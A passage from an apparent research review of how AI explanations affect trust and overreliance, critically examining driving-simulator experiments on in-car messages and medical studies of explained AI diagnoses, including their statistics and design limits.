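| Planned path | +15.5 | No reliable difference |
| Both | +20.8 | No reliable difference |

Two of the displays raised trust, and a different one made drivers feel more aware. The car failed in the same six places for all four groups, so better driving can't explain why the drivers who saw its planned path trusted it more. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because only 12 drivers saw each display. For the planned path alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 29 points.

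Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures analysed. After allowing for drivers' awareness and other factors, the researchers found no reliable difference between the displays in how often drivers took over (p = 0.2). Time of day and type of hazard mattered much more. Drivers did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays could still help indirectly by making drivers more aware, since drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to take over. That is plausible, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, so someone who had just avoided a crash may have overestimated how aware they had been.

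The extra trust might also be more reasonable than it looks. A driver who sees on the display that the car's planned path goes through a pedestrian has a chance to act, so a car with the display may be safer to supervise than one without it, even if both drive equally badly. Trust was about eight points higher after failures with visible hazards than after those with hidden ones. The car failed in both cases, so drivers may have been partly rating how well they could cope with its mistakes. But the extra trust would be justified only if the display helped drivers take over more often, which the experiment did not clearly show.

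## Can a car's explanations distract, alarm or lull the person inside?

In the silent-failure experiment, drivers who could see the car's planned path trusted it more but took over no more reliably. A car's explanations can do harm in other ways besides raising trust too far. Hearing or reading a message takes attention. The message can also reveal something that worries a passenger, or leave a driver feeling so well informed that they stop watching the road. How much each problem matters depends on whether the person is steering, supervising or just riding.

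### Messages to a driver who is steering

An early and much-cited experiment found that the wrong kind of message can make people drive worse. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered and controlled their speed over a 12-kilometre course, but the car braked automatically when a crash seemed imminent, for instance when someone stepped into the road. A quarter of them heard no message when the car braked. The others heard either an action message ("Car is braking"), a reason message ("Obstacle ahead") or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

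Students who heard only the action message ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Among students who heard no action message, adding the reason made no difference.

Drivers who heard the combined message drove best but reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason reported the least. Reason messages also improved drivers' ratings of the car on qualities such as intelligence and reliability.

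The driving result is less solid than it looks, because Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge excursions differed. If the six measures were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 0.05 significance threshold by accident would be about one in four. The reported statistic for excursions corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and a strict correction for six tests would raise that to about 0.065.

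The published numbers for the emotion scores are inconsistent. The test statistic, F(1, 60) = 5.90, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but the paper gives p < 0.001. The paper also describes the score as an average of ratings from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning better feelings. But the printed averages, 15.57 for the combined message and 11.75 without the action message, are off that scale and imply the opposite of what the text reports. They would make sense if the researchers had added up three ratings of negative feelings without reversing them. In that case the combined message did feel worst, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

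Koo and colleagues propose that "Car is braking" made drivers passive by implying that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully even though the car controlled only the brakes. They also propose that the combined message gave drivers too much to process. They did not measure passivity or mental load, and the results fit neither idea well. Drivers drove best with the combined message, which included the words "Car is braking." The paper also raises a simpler possibility, that an action message alone leaves drivers wondering why the car is braking just when they need to steer.

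Timing may explain some of the bad feeling. The voice and the braking came about a second apart, and the combined sentence takes longer than that to say, so drivers probably felt the car brake before they heard why. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, passengers heard both parts well in advance and had no driving to do, and they were not significantly more anxious than on a silent ride.

A longer message can also delay a driver's response. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024) tested 39 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car that gave control back to them for parts of each drive. During those parts, a voice warned them of hazards eight seconds ahead. One version described the situation ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), another gave its consequence ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), and a third gave both.

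Drivers began to steer 6.15 seconds after the start of the two-part message, compared with 4.67 seconds when the message gave only the consequence. If the car kept its speed, the longer message left them less than two seconds before the hazard instead of more than three. When the message gave only the description, they took 4.89 seconds, which was not reliably faster than with both parts.

Nobody crashed, and braking times did not differ significantly, so Wang doubts that message length caused the steering delay. But average braking times also rose with message length, from 4.39 seconds with the consequence alone to 5.18 with both parts, and not everyone braked, so the test could have missed a real difference. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to listen to a longer sentence.

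Even so, 21 of the 39 drivers ranked the two-part version first, and only four chose the consequence alone. Wang's drivers liked the message that went with the slowest steering, and Koo's disliked the one that went with the best lane keeping. A carmaker that chose its messages by drivers' preferences could have picked the less safe option in both cases.

The way a car delivers an explanation may matter as well as the words. In an earlier experiment with 24 drivers, Wang found that in-car agents with a robot body caused more visual distraction than voice agents. Drivers preferred agents that spoke in a conversational style, and they drove better with them.

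Information may be easier to absorb when some of it is shown and some is spoken. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) tested this in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* with 41 people learning to drive on a racetrack. Participants watched an AI coach drive a simulated car and then drove the same track themselves. One group watched without instruction. The second heard where to position the car, and the third heard the positions and the reasons for them. The fourth saw the best path drawn on the track and heard only the reasons.

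People in the all-spoken group said the amount of information was overwhelming, and they did not learn to follow the ideal path significantly better than the group without instruction. People who saw the path and heard the reasons did learn to follow it significantly better, and they did not complain of overload. However, the group that heard only positions also learned to follow the path, so speech alone did not prevent learning. The all-spoken group rated its mental load highest (14.2) and those who saw the path rated theirs lowest (11.9), but with about ten people in each group, the differences were not significant.

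The learners in this study had to remember what they heard and use it later, while a passenger in a self-driving car can ignore a sentence that doesn't seem important. The result is more relevant to a driver who has seconds to act on a message, though the learners didn't have to drive while they listened.

### When detail worries a passenger

Passengers have attention to spare, but they can do little about what they learn. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) asked whether passengers might be better off not knowing how often a car misidentifies what is around it. Thirty-nine people wore virtual-reality headsets for three rides of about four minutes each in a simulated Level 4 car. On every ride, the car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions while a voice explained its driving.

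On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any mistake, using "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a red light. On the other two rides, they were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." One of these rides had a single recognition error in 22 explanations, when the voice called a car a van. The other had errors in 12 of 24, including one where the voice said a green traffic light was switched off.

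During each ride, people could press a button whenever an explanation or a decision by the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterward, they rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

| Explanations | Anxiety | Perceived safety | Urge to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, no visible errors | 2.81 | 4.89 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 in 22 wrong | 2.79 | 4.93 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
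| Specific, half wrong | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

According to the abstract, anxiety rose when specific explanations revealed recognition errors. But it rose only when half of the explanations contained an error. With a single error, people were no more anxious than with vague explanations, so specific detail did not seem alarming in itself.

The vague explanations hid every mistake, but people felt no safer with them than with specific explanations that contained one error. In six comments, people complained that the vague explanations were unintelligible, and in five, about the vagueness itself. One person, however, found the general terms reassuring because they were always correct.

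Vague explanations did prevent the anxiety people felt on the half-wrong ride. A company whose car often misidentifies things could therefore keep its passengers calmer with vague explanations, but it would be hiding a real weakness. The extra anxiety was unnecessary in the simulator, where the mistakes never affected the driving, but on a real road people would have good reason to worry about a car that can't detect whether a traffic light is working.

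The same worry could be useful to a driver who has to supervise the car. On the half-wrong ride, one participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. Participants also felt a significantly stronger urge to take over on this ride than on the vague one, though not significantly stronger than on the ride with one error. Nobody could take control, so the experiment can't show whether anxious people would have intervened, or done so at the right moment.

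There was no silent ride either, so we don't know whether any of these explanations made people more or less anxious than hearing nothing. Each type of explanation also had its own route through the same simulated town. The researchers designed the routes to be similar, but differences in traffic could have affected the ratings. Five people complained of aggressive driving after the half-wrong ride, compared with one after the vague ride. The half-wrong ride's route may have been rougher, or the wrong explanations may have made similar driving seem worse.

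### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is right

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by changing the explanation but not the driving. They showed 232 people short online videos of a simulated self-driving car in scenes such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or a flat tyre at high speed. Each person saw nine scenes three times each, with a different explanation each time. The explanations appeared on the dashboard and came through the speakers.

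The first version was accurate, as in "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong, so the message might describe the car as merging right for a cyclist when it was slowing for a pedestrian. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
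|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People's confidence in the car's driving fell by almost half, although they had watched the same driving each time. This drop may be reasonable, though the researchers call it surprising. If the system that steers the car also supplies the explanation, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is evidence that it detects road users poorly. If separate software writes the explanation, as GPT-4V did for the skin-lesion classifier, the mistake is only weak evidence about the driving, and people who take control because of it may be overriding a car that drives well. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of system they have.

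Errors lowered satisfaction and confidence more when they implied danger. Some wrong action messages described a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash if the car had made it. After these, satisfaction and confidence were each about 0.45 points lower than after other wrong action messages. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and people's preference for taking control did not reliably differ.

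A wrong reason lowered people's comfort less in scenes they considered more dangerous. The abstract's statement that potential harm amplified the effect of errors therefore holds for the harm that a wrong message implied, but not for the danger of the scene.

Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the action right before the reason, but their results don't clearly support this order. A wrong reason alone lowered every score by more than the further addition of a wrong action did. This may be because the first mistake in a message does more damage than the second, whichever it is. Checking that would require a version with a wrong action and a right reason, which the study didn't include.

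These results are almost the opposite of those for written medical advice, to which the public deferred. Kaufman and colleagues point out that anyone with basic knowledge of driving can spot errors in a car's explanation more easily than a lay person can spot errors in a medical diagnosis. If the car mentions a cyclist while the passenger is looking at a pedestrian, the passenger can see the mistake at once.

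But the experiment also made the errors unusually easy to notice. People watched each scene three times, could compare the explanations, and had nothing else to do. They also rated the car instead of deciding whether to take over from it. A passenger who hears one wrong sentence on the way to work might not notice it, or might soon forget it. Even in the experiment, people's general trust in automated vehicles was about the same afterwards as before, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

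A passenger who can see the road can check whether a pedestrian is there, but not whether the car detected the pedestrian early enough or responded in the best way. Doctors who checked an AI's account of a chest X-ray faced a similar limit. Fog or a parked van may also hide what the explanation describes, and then the passenger has to take the explanation on trust.

The experiment didn't include a car that gave no explanations, so we can't tell from it whether a car that is often wrong about its own driving should explain itself at all. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that carmakers should use explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate. They also warn that wrong explanations could lead the driver of a Level 3 car to take control at a bad moment, but their experiment tested only passengers.

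### Do explanations take drivers' eyes off the road?

People can check a car's explanation against the road only if they are watching the road, and drivers who trust automation more tend to watch it less. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), 48 drivers supervised a simulated automated car for half an hour while a tablet on the steering wheel played videos. The drivers had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared.

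The half of the drivers who scored as more trusting on a questionnaire spent longer looking at the videos and braked more slowly. They also failed more often to brake within the 2.1 seconds allowed, although this difference had disappeared by the last ten minutes. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, also reports that more trusting drivers paid less attention to monitoring.

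Zhang and colleagues did not test explanations, so their study does not show that explanations make drivers inattentive, even though explanations often raise trust. They also did not assign people to trust the car more or less, so the trusting drivers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed the videos or how seriously they took the task. An explanation could raise trust and still draw a driver's attention to a hazard, so its effect on attention needs a direct test.

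In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), thirty drivers each took three simulated highway drives of about ten minutes. The car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around a stopped vehicle, so drivers had to take over when one blocked their lane. Each drive included four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in the driver's lane.

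Drivers also had a reason to look away from the road. They earned a point each time they found a Q among Os on a touchscreen, and the highest scorers won cash. They lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or last-minute automatic braking.

Everyone took three drives, in varying order. On one, the car gave no messages. On another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead," which resembles a reason message. On the third, the voice added either "No action needed" or "Take control now," telling the driver what to do.

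| Measure | No message | Hazard alert | Alert and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Distance from stopped vehicle before changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

The messages cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third and raised their trust. Each driver also completed a silent drive for comparison, so this is good evidence that the messages caused both changes. Drivers who got the alert and the instruction rated their awareness of the situation significantly higher than on the silent drive. They may have known more about the stopped vehicles, but because they looked at the road less, they had less chance to see anything the car did not announce.

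Drivers also seem to have waited for instructions. They left their lane 85 metres from the stopped vehicle when the voice told them what to do, and 130 metres from it when they heard only the alert. Drivers got the alert earlier when there were instructions, so a lack of time can't explain why they moved later. But neither distance differed significantly from the 97 metres on the silent drive, so the messages as a whole did not clearly make people take over too late.

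Petersen and colleagues regard less time watching the road as a benefit, because it lets drivers do something else. According to the abstract, better awareness improved performance on the touchscreen task. But the messages alone did not reliably raise drivers' scores on that task. Higher trust was associated with higher scores mainly on the drive with full instructions.

Looking away was sensible in this experiment because the car announced every stopped vehicle correctly and no other traffic was moving. In a real Level 2 car, it would be overreliance. The alerts were never missing or wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether drivers who had come to depend on them would have noticed the danger in time.

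It also can't show that the effect came from explaining what was ahead rather than from having any reliable alarm. Drivers looked at the road about equally little whether they heard the alert alone or the alert and the instruction. A simple chime before each stopped vehicle might have had the same effect, because drivers who expect a warning have less need to keep checking, but no drive used chimes.

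Li and colleagues inferred that drivers withdrew when the car had no display. So messages that let drivers look away during a paid side task may have a different effect on drivers with nothing else to do.

There is even less evidence about missed takeovers. The silent-failure experiment tested them most directly, but its drivers had practised on a failure beforehand, so they had good reason to keep watching. Most people who buy such a car will not have had that practice.

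Some research on Level 3 cars has studied explanations together with differences in reliability. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) reports in its title an increase in trust, as shown by drivers' behaviour. Relying more on a reliable system can be appropriate, but an unreliable system is a harder case. *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, notes that researchers had not fully examined how transparency affects driver performance when the system is unreliable.

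The evidence may be thin partly because researchers have studied distraction and explanations separately. In *Explainability in Automated Driving*, Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) observe that distraction researchers treat inattention as something to detect and warn against, while explanation researchers concentrate on the system's decisions. They argue that an explanation's value depends on what the driver has already seen. When the car slows for a pedestrian, a message explaining why adds little and takes some attention if the driver is already watching the pedestrian, but it could prevent an accident if the driver has not noticed them.

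For now, the claim that explanations lull drivers into missing hazards is plausible but unproven. Petersen and colleagues showed that reliable messages can make people look at the road less, but that is only the first step towards missing a hazard. The danger would come when the car fails to detect a hazard and so can't announce it. A driver who has learned to wait for "Take control now" would hear nothing and could easily assume the road was clear.

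## How much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were done?

Petersen and colleagues considered it a benefit that their spoken alerts let drivers look at the road less, but in a Level 2 car this would be overreliance. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, 2025), a review of 25 papers on explanations in automated vehicles, treated the same eye movements as an indirect measure of trust. The same eye-movement data can therefore be reported as evidence that explanations build trust or that they make drivers inattentive.

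### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers have asked people about trust far more often than they have recorded what people do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance. It defines reliance as a user's willingness to give the machine control, which is closer to an intention than to behaviour. All but one of the papers Ranjan and colleagues reviewed used questionnaires, and only four studies collected physiological data such as eye movements.

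The questionnaires also differ. Eleven of the 25 papers on vehicles used an established questionnaire, seven used one written for the study, and six combined the two. One established questionnaire covers six qualities, including competence, predictability and faith. Another measures trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. A message that made a car seem more predictable but no more competent could raise one score more than the other. Ranjan and colleagues call a questionnaire "validated" if earlier researchers had used it to measure trust, but earlier use doesn't show that its scores predict what people will do.

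Raees and Papangelis conclude from their 22 experiments that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. They don't calculate an average correlation between trust and reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, people who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more. They were more likely to give up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, but less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

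Explanations seem to raise trust a little on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the paper's own scale. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. Those differences could lie in the systems, the people or the ways of measuring trust.

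### How often the AI was wrong

An experiment can't detect overreliance if the AI never makes a mistake. The table shows how often the AI or car was wrong in the main experiments described so far, and what the researchers compared the explanations with.

| Experiment | How often the AI or car was wrong | Explanations compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, public | 2 of 12 images | Bare recommendation |
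| Xu and colleagues, doctors | About 21% of images | Bare recommendation |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35% of cases, depending on format | No AI, short answer |
| Khanna and colleagues | About 27% of the question bank | Bare recommendation |
| Kayser and colleagues | 30% of X-rays | Bare recommendation |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 predictions came from a biased model | No AI, bare prediction |
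| Du and colleagues | Never | Silent car |
| Petersen and colleagues | Alerts never wrong | Silent car |
| Li and colleagues | No planned mistakes | No display |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Driving never wrong, up to half of explanations wrong | Vague explanations |
| Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues | Driving never wrong, two-thirds of explanations wrong | Accurate explanations |
| Wang, Yan and colleagues | Failed at all six test events | No display |

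All the medical experiments mixed good advice with bad. In the driving experiments, the car either drove properly throughout or failed at every test event. When the car never fails, trusting it more is always right. When it fails every time, a driver who distrusts it completely and always takes over gets a perfect score, so the experiment can't count needless takeovers. Explanations seem to cause overreliance in medicine and build trust in cars partly because of the mistakes that researchers chose to include.

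A few driving studies have come closer to a fair test. Ranjan and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which drivers who had learned about an automated car's limits reacted better and steered more safely than others when the system failed to act. But a warning about what a car can't do is different from an explanation of why it is braking. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* examines reliability and transparency in a Level 3 car, and notes that earlier research on how the two interact reached mixed conclusions.

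Mistakes also affect how long extra trust lasts. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) describes research in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once a car had clearly shown its limits. A rise in trust measured before any failure may therefore disappear after the first one. In medicine it may last longer, because a patient who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for months.

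### Compared with what?

The same explanation can look very helpful, slightly helpful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Khanna and colleagues tested medical students, who scored about nine points higher with GPT-4o's explained answers than on a separate test without AI, but only three points higher than with its answers alone. Even with the explanations, the students scored slightly lower than GPT-4o would have on its own.

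Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 33 studies. People given AI advice with explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people with no AI (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). At that size, the average person with explained advice would do better than about 70% of people without AI.

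When both groups had the AI's advice and only one had explanations, the difference shrank to 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). The average person with explanations would do better than only about 54% of those without them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) describes an early experiment with all three conditions and a similar result. The AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further.

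Even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.05 standard deviations in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The most common concerns were unclear methods for assigning people to groups and selective reporting of results.

The meta-analysis also suggests that the results of studies of accuracy conflict less than they seem to. Chance could explain about half of the variation between results. After Haag removed five outliers from the 68 results, chance could explain all but 15% of the remaining variation. Removing outliers always makes results look more consistent, but this still suggests that many of the studies that found an effect and many that found none were measuring a similar small benefit, and that their results differed by chance.

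Haag measured accuracy, not reliance, so explanations could have led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often and still produced the small average gain. This may be why reviewers of the field can give different impressions. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite five studies as evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list both example-based and feature-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. Both could be right, and a pooled estimate of overreliance would help to settle the matter, but Haag's analysis doesn't provide one.

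Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation by showing the advice first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design and argues for measuring people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust. But this design may underestimate the explanation's effect, because someone who has just accepted a prediction has little reason to change their mind when the explanation appears.

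### Do people get to learn from mistakes?

Most participants never find out which of the AI's answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the correct answer after each case.

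Berger and colleagues compared human-AI teams with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). In studies with both, the teams did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

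This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or a less accurate AI, which is easier for a person and an AI together to beat. A score below zero also doesn't mean that explanations made people perform worse. The medical students who saw GPT-4o's reasons would score below zero, even though the reasons raised their average accuracy.

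If Berger and colleagues are right, experiments without feedback make explanations look worse than they would be in some jobs. A dermatologist who sends a mole for biopsy eventually learns whether the AI was right, and a driver can often tell within seconds by looking through the windscreen. Someone checking a mole at home may never find out, so an experiment without feedback is a fairly realistic test of that situation.

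### Small samples and artificial settings

Ranjan and colleagues found 14 studies that tested whether explanations raise trust in automated vehicles. Seven found a significant rise, though in two of them it depended on the timing of the explanation or on how risky the situation seemed. The other seven found no significant effect, and none of the 14 found a fall in trust. These results should not be read as an even split between studies that support explanations and studies that don't.

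The median experiment in the review had 40 participants. If half of them saw explanations and half didn't, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The correlation that Atf and Lewis report corresponds to a difference of about 0.4, which an experiment of that size and design would detect less than a quarter of the time. Experiments in which everyone tries every version need fewer people, but many of the experiments that found no effect may still have missed a real one.

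Small experiments can also exaggerate an effect, because only a large difference will reach statistical significance. Five of the eight studies in the review with 40 participants or fewer found a rise in trust, compared with two of the six larger ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers published small studies mainly when they found an effect, although with 14 studies it could be chance.

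Small samples can make medical studies appear to disagree too. *Fool Me Once?* found that written explanations did harm, while Spitzer's smaller experiment did not clearly show that step-by-step reasons misled radiologists. These results don't contradict each other, because Spitzer's radiologists saw so little wrong advice that the reasons could have made them follow it anywhere from about 10 percentage points less often to about 14 points more often.

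Testing mostly novices probably makes overreliance look worse than it would be among experts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, and about half of the papers acknowledged the limits of testing lay people on tasks outside their expertise. Novices are the right people to test for an app that the public will use at home, but not for hospital software, because they lack the knowledge that might lead a clinician to reject bad advice.

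Online images may bias the results in the same direction. A doctor who sees only a photograph can't ask the patient how long the rash has been there or whether it itches, so they have fewer reasons to doubt the AI. But other features of an experiment may make overreliance look rarer than it is. Participants know that someone is testing their judgement, and they concentrate on one case at a time for less than an hour. A tired doctor at the end of a shift, or a driver on the same motorway for the hundredth time, may check the AI much less.

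People in driving studies face no real danger, which probably makes them calmer than they would be on the road and more willing to say they trust the car. Fourteen of the papers that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed used driving simulators and eight used videos. Twelve involved fully automated vehicles, which nobody has to supervise.

Reviewers can't fix this by collecting more papers of the same kind. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review from Queensland University of Technology, covers 59 articles published up to April 2024. According to a summary of the review, explaining why the car does something is more effective than describing what it is doing, and future research should include tests in the real world. Rakotonirainy and colleagues have since based a preliminary framework on observations in instrumented vehicles and interviews after the drives. This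 kind of study can show when people want an explanation, but without a comparison group it can't measure how much the explanation changes what they do.

### Older models and rarer mistakes

In several of the medical experiments, GPT-4, GPT-4V or GPT-4o wrote the advice or explanations. These models are generations behind the strongest models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes.

More accurate models should make explained advice more useful on average. Alufaisan and Marusich found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. If models make fewer mistakes, there will also be fewer occasions when an explanation could mislead someone. But people may be more likely to accept each remaining mistake, because it follows a long run of good advice. Newer models might offset this if they are better at detecting and reporting uncertainty in their answers. The experiments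 with older models can't show which effect will be stronger.

Better models will also make overreliance harder to study. If an AI were wrong in 2% of cases, almost four in five people judging 12 images would receive no wrong advice. To collect as many judgements on wrong advice as Kayser and colleagues did, researchers would need about 100,000 judgements in total. They will probably have to plant mistakes instead, as some already do, but planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own.

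The pooled results are also dated. Atf and Lewis focused on systems that don't generate text. Haag included explanations that mark important features, show similar examples or describe what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. So neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about the fluent written rationales that seem to mislead people most. Haag found no significant difference between the three types of explanation, but that isn't evidence that written rationales would be just as safe.

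Advances in AI affect the driving experiments less directly, because researchers usually scripted what the car did and said. The results depend more on how people react to automation, so they will become outdated as more people ride in automated cars and learn what to expect.

### Disagreements that remain

Some differences appear within a single experiment, so differences in method between studies can't explain them. In *Fool Me Once?*, the same people saw predictions from the same classifier, and when the advice was wrong, they were less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps. The format of the explanation seems to matter, although Haag compared formats and found no clear difference between them.

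People also respond differently to the same explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) studied need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. Two otherwise identical experiments could therefore reach opposite results if one recruited more people who enjoy hard thinking. This result is surprising, since we might expect such people to be better at spotting weak reasons, so it needs to be replicated.

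The disagreement is harder to explain among people who know little about the subject. Explanations helped people judge an AI's answers to exam problems they couldn't solve, but written explanations made the public more likely to follow an AI's wrong diagnoses of moles. Both experiments included right and wrong answers and compared explanations with the AI's answer alone. The AI was wrong much more often in the exam experiment, which had only about 25 people in each group, so chance or design could account for some of the difference. But the subject may matter more, since a novice can probably check a calculation more easily than a description of a mole.

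## Which design choices keep the benefit and limit overreliance?

Developers can choose when an explanation appears, what it contains and who sees it, though they can't make advice about a mole as easy to check as a calculation. Researchers have proposed several such choices to keep the benefit of good advice while reducing the harm from bad advice. The evidence for most of them comes from only one or two experiments.

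### Should people decide before they see the advice?

Someone who sees the AI's diagnosis first may start from it and notice mainly the signs that fit, a bias known as anchoring. Writing down their own diagnosis beforehand gives them something to compare with the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested both orders in their skin-image experiments. About half of the participants answered alone and then saw the advice (human-first). The rest saw the advice together with the photograph (AI-first), gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

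The order made little difference to final accuracy. Among the public, the two groups differed by half a percentage point (p = 0.65). Among the primary care doctors, they differed by two points (p = 0.57), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine points in one direction to five in the other, so the order could still matter a good deal for them.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless see clear evidence for human-first. They point to the share of "deferential" people, those who were wrong every time the AI was wrong. Among the public, AI-first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who saw written rationales. But the 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so this rise amounts to three or four people. It is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the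 largest of four such comparisons.

Both results could still be right. If people follow advice more often when they see it first, this helps them when the advice is right and hurts them when it is wrong. With an AI that is right about four times in five, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out.

Earlier research gives a reason to offer help sooner. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) to diagnose nine simulated patients by requesting information about them. GPs who saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting any information diagnosed 69% of the patients correctly, compared with 63% for GPs without help (p = 0.027). Those who saw a list only after giving a first diagnosis scored 65%, which was not reliably better than no help. The trial shows that early suggestions help, but it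 doesn't establish that they help more than late ones, because the two groups' confidence intervals overlap.

Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that doctors form their first ideas within seconds, and that these ideas determine which questions they ask. If advice comes late, the doctor may already have failed to ask about the symptom that mattered. Doctors may also not use advice they have to request. In an earlier trial the researchers cite, junior doctors consulted a diagnostic system only about 2% of the time.

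These findings conflict less than they seem to with the case for having doctors make their own judgment first. The GPs' lists contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the right one. The GPs had no single answer to defer to, and seeing a list of possibilities early can broaden a doctor's thinking. Xu's doctors saw only one diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong, and seeing a single answer early can narrow the options a doctor considers. A ranked list may act more like a single answer, since the radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues followed most of the wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 put first.

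In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested with 70 clinicians whether the AI should assess a case before or after the clinician. In both versions, the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with their usual resources. In a trial of this size, a three-point gap is weak evidence that either order is better. Because both versions included the synthesis, the comparison can't show how much it contributed.

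*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two workflows and found that doctors became substantially more accurate whether the AI's input came during or after their own reasoning. It also found that they occasionally gave up a correct first diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

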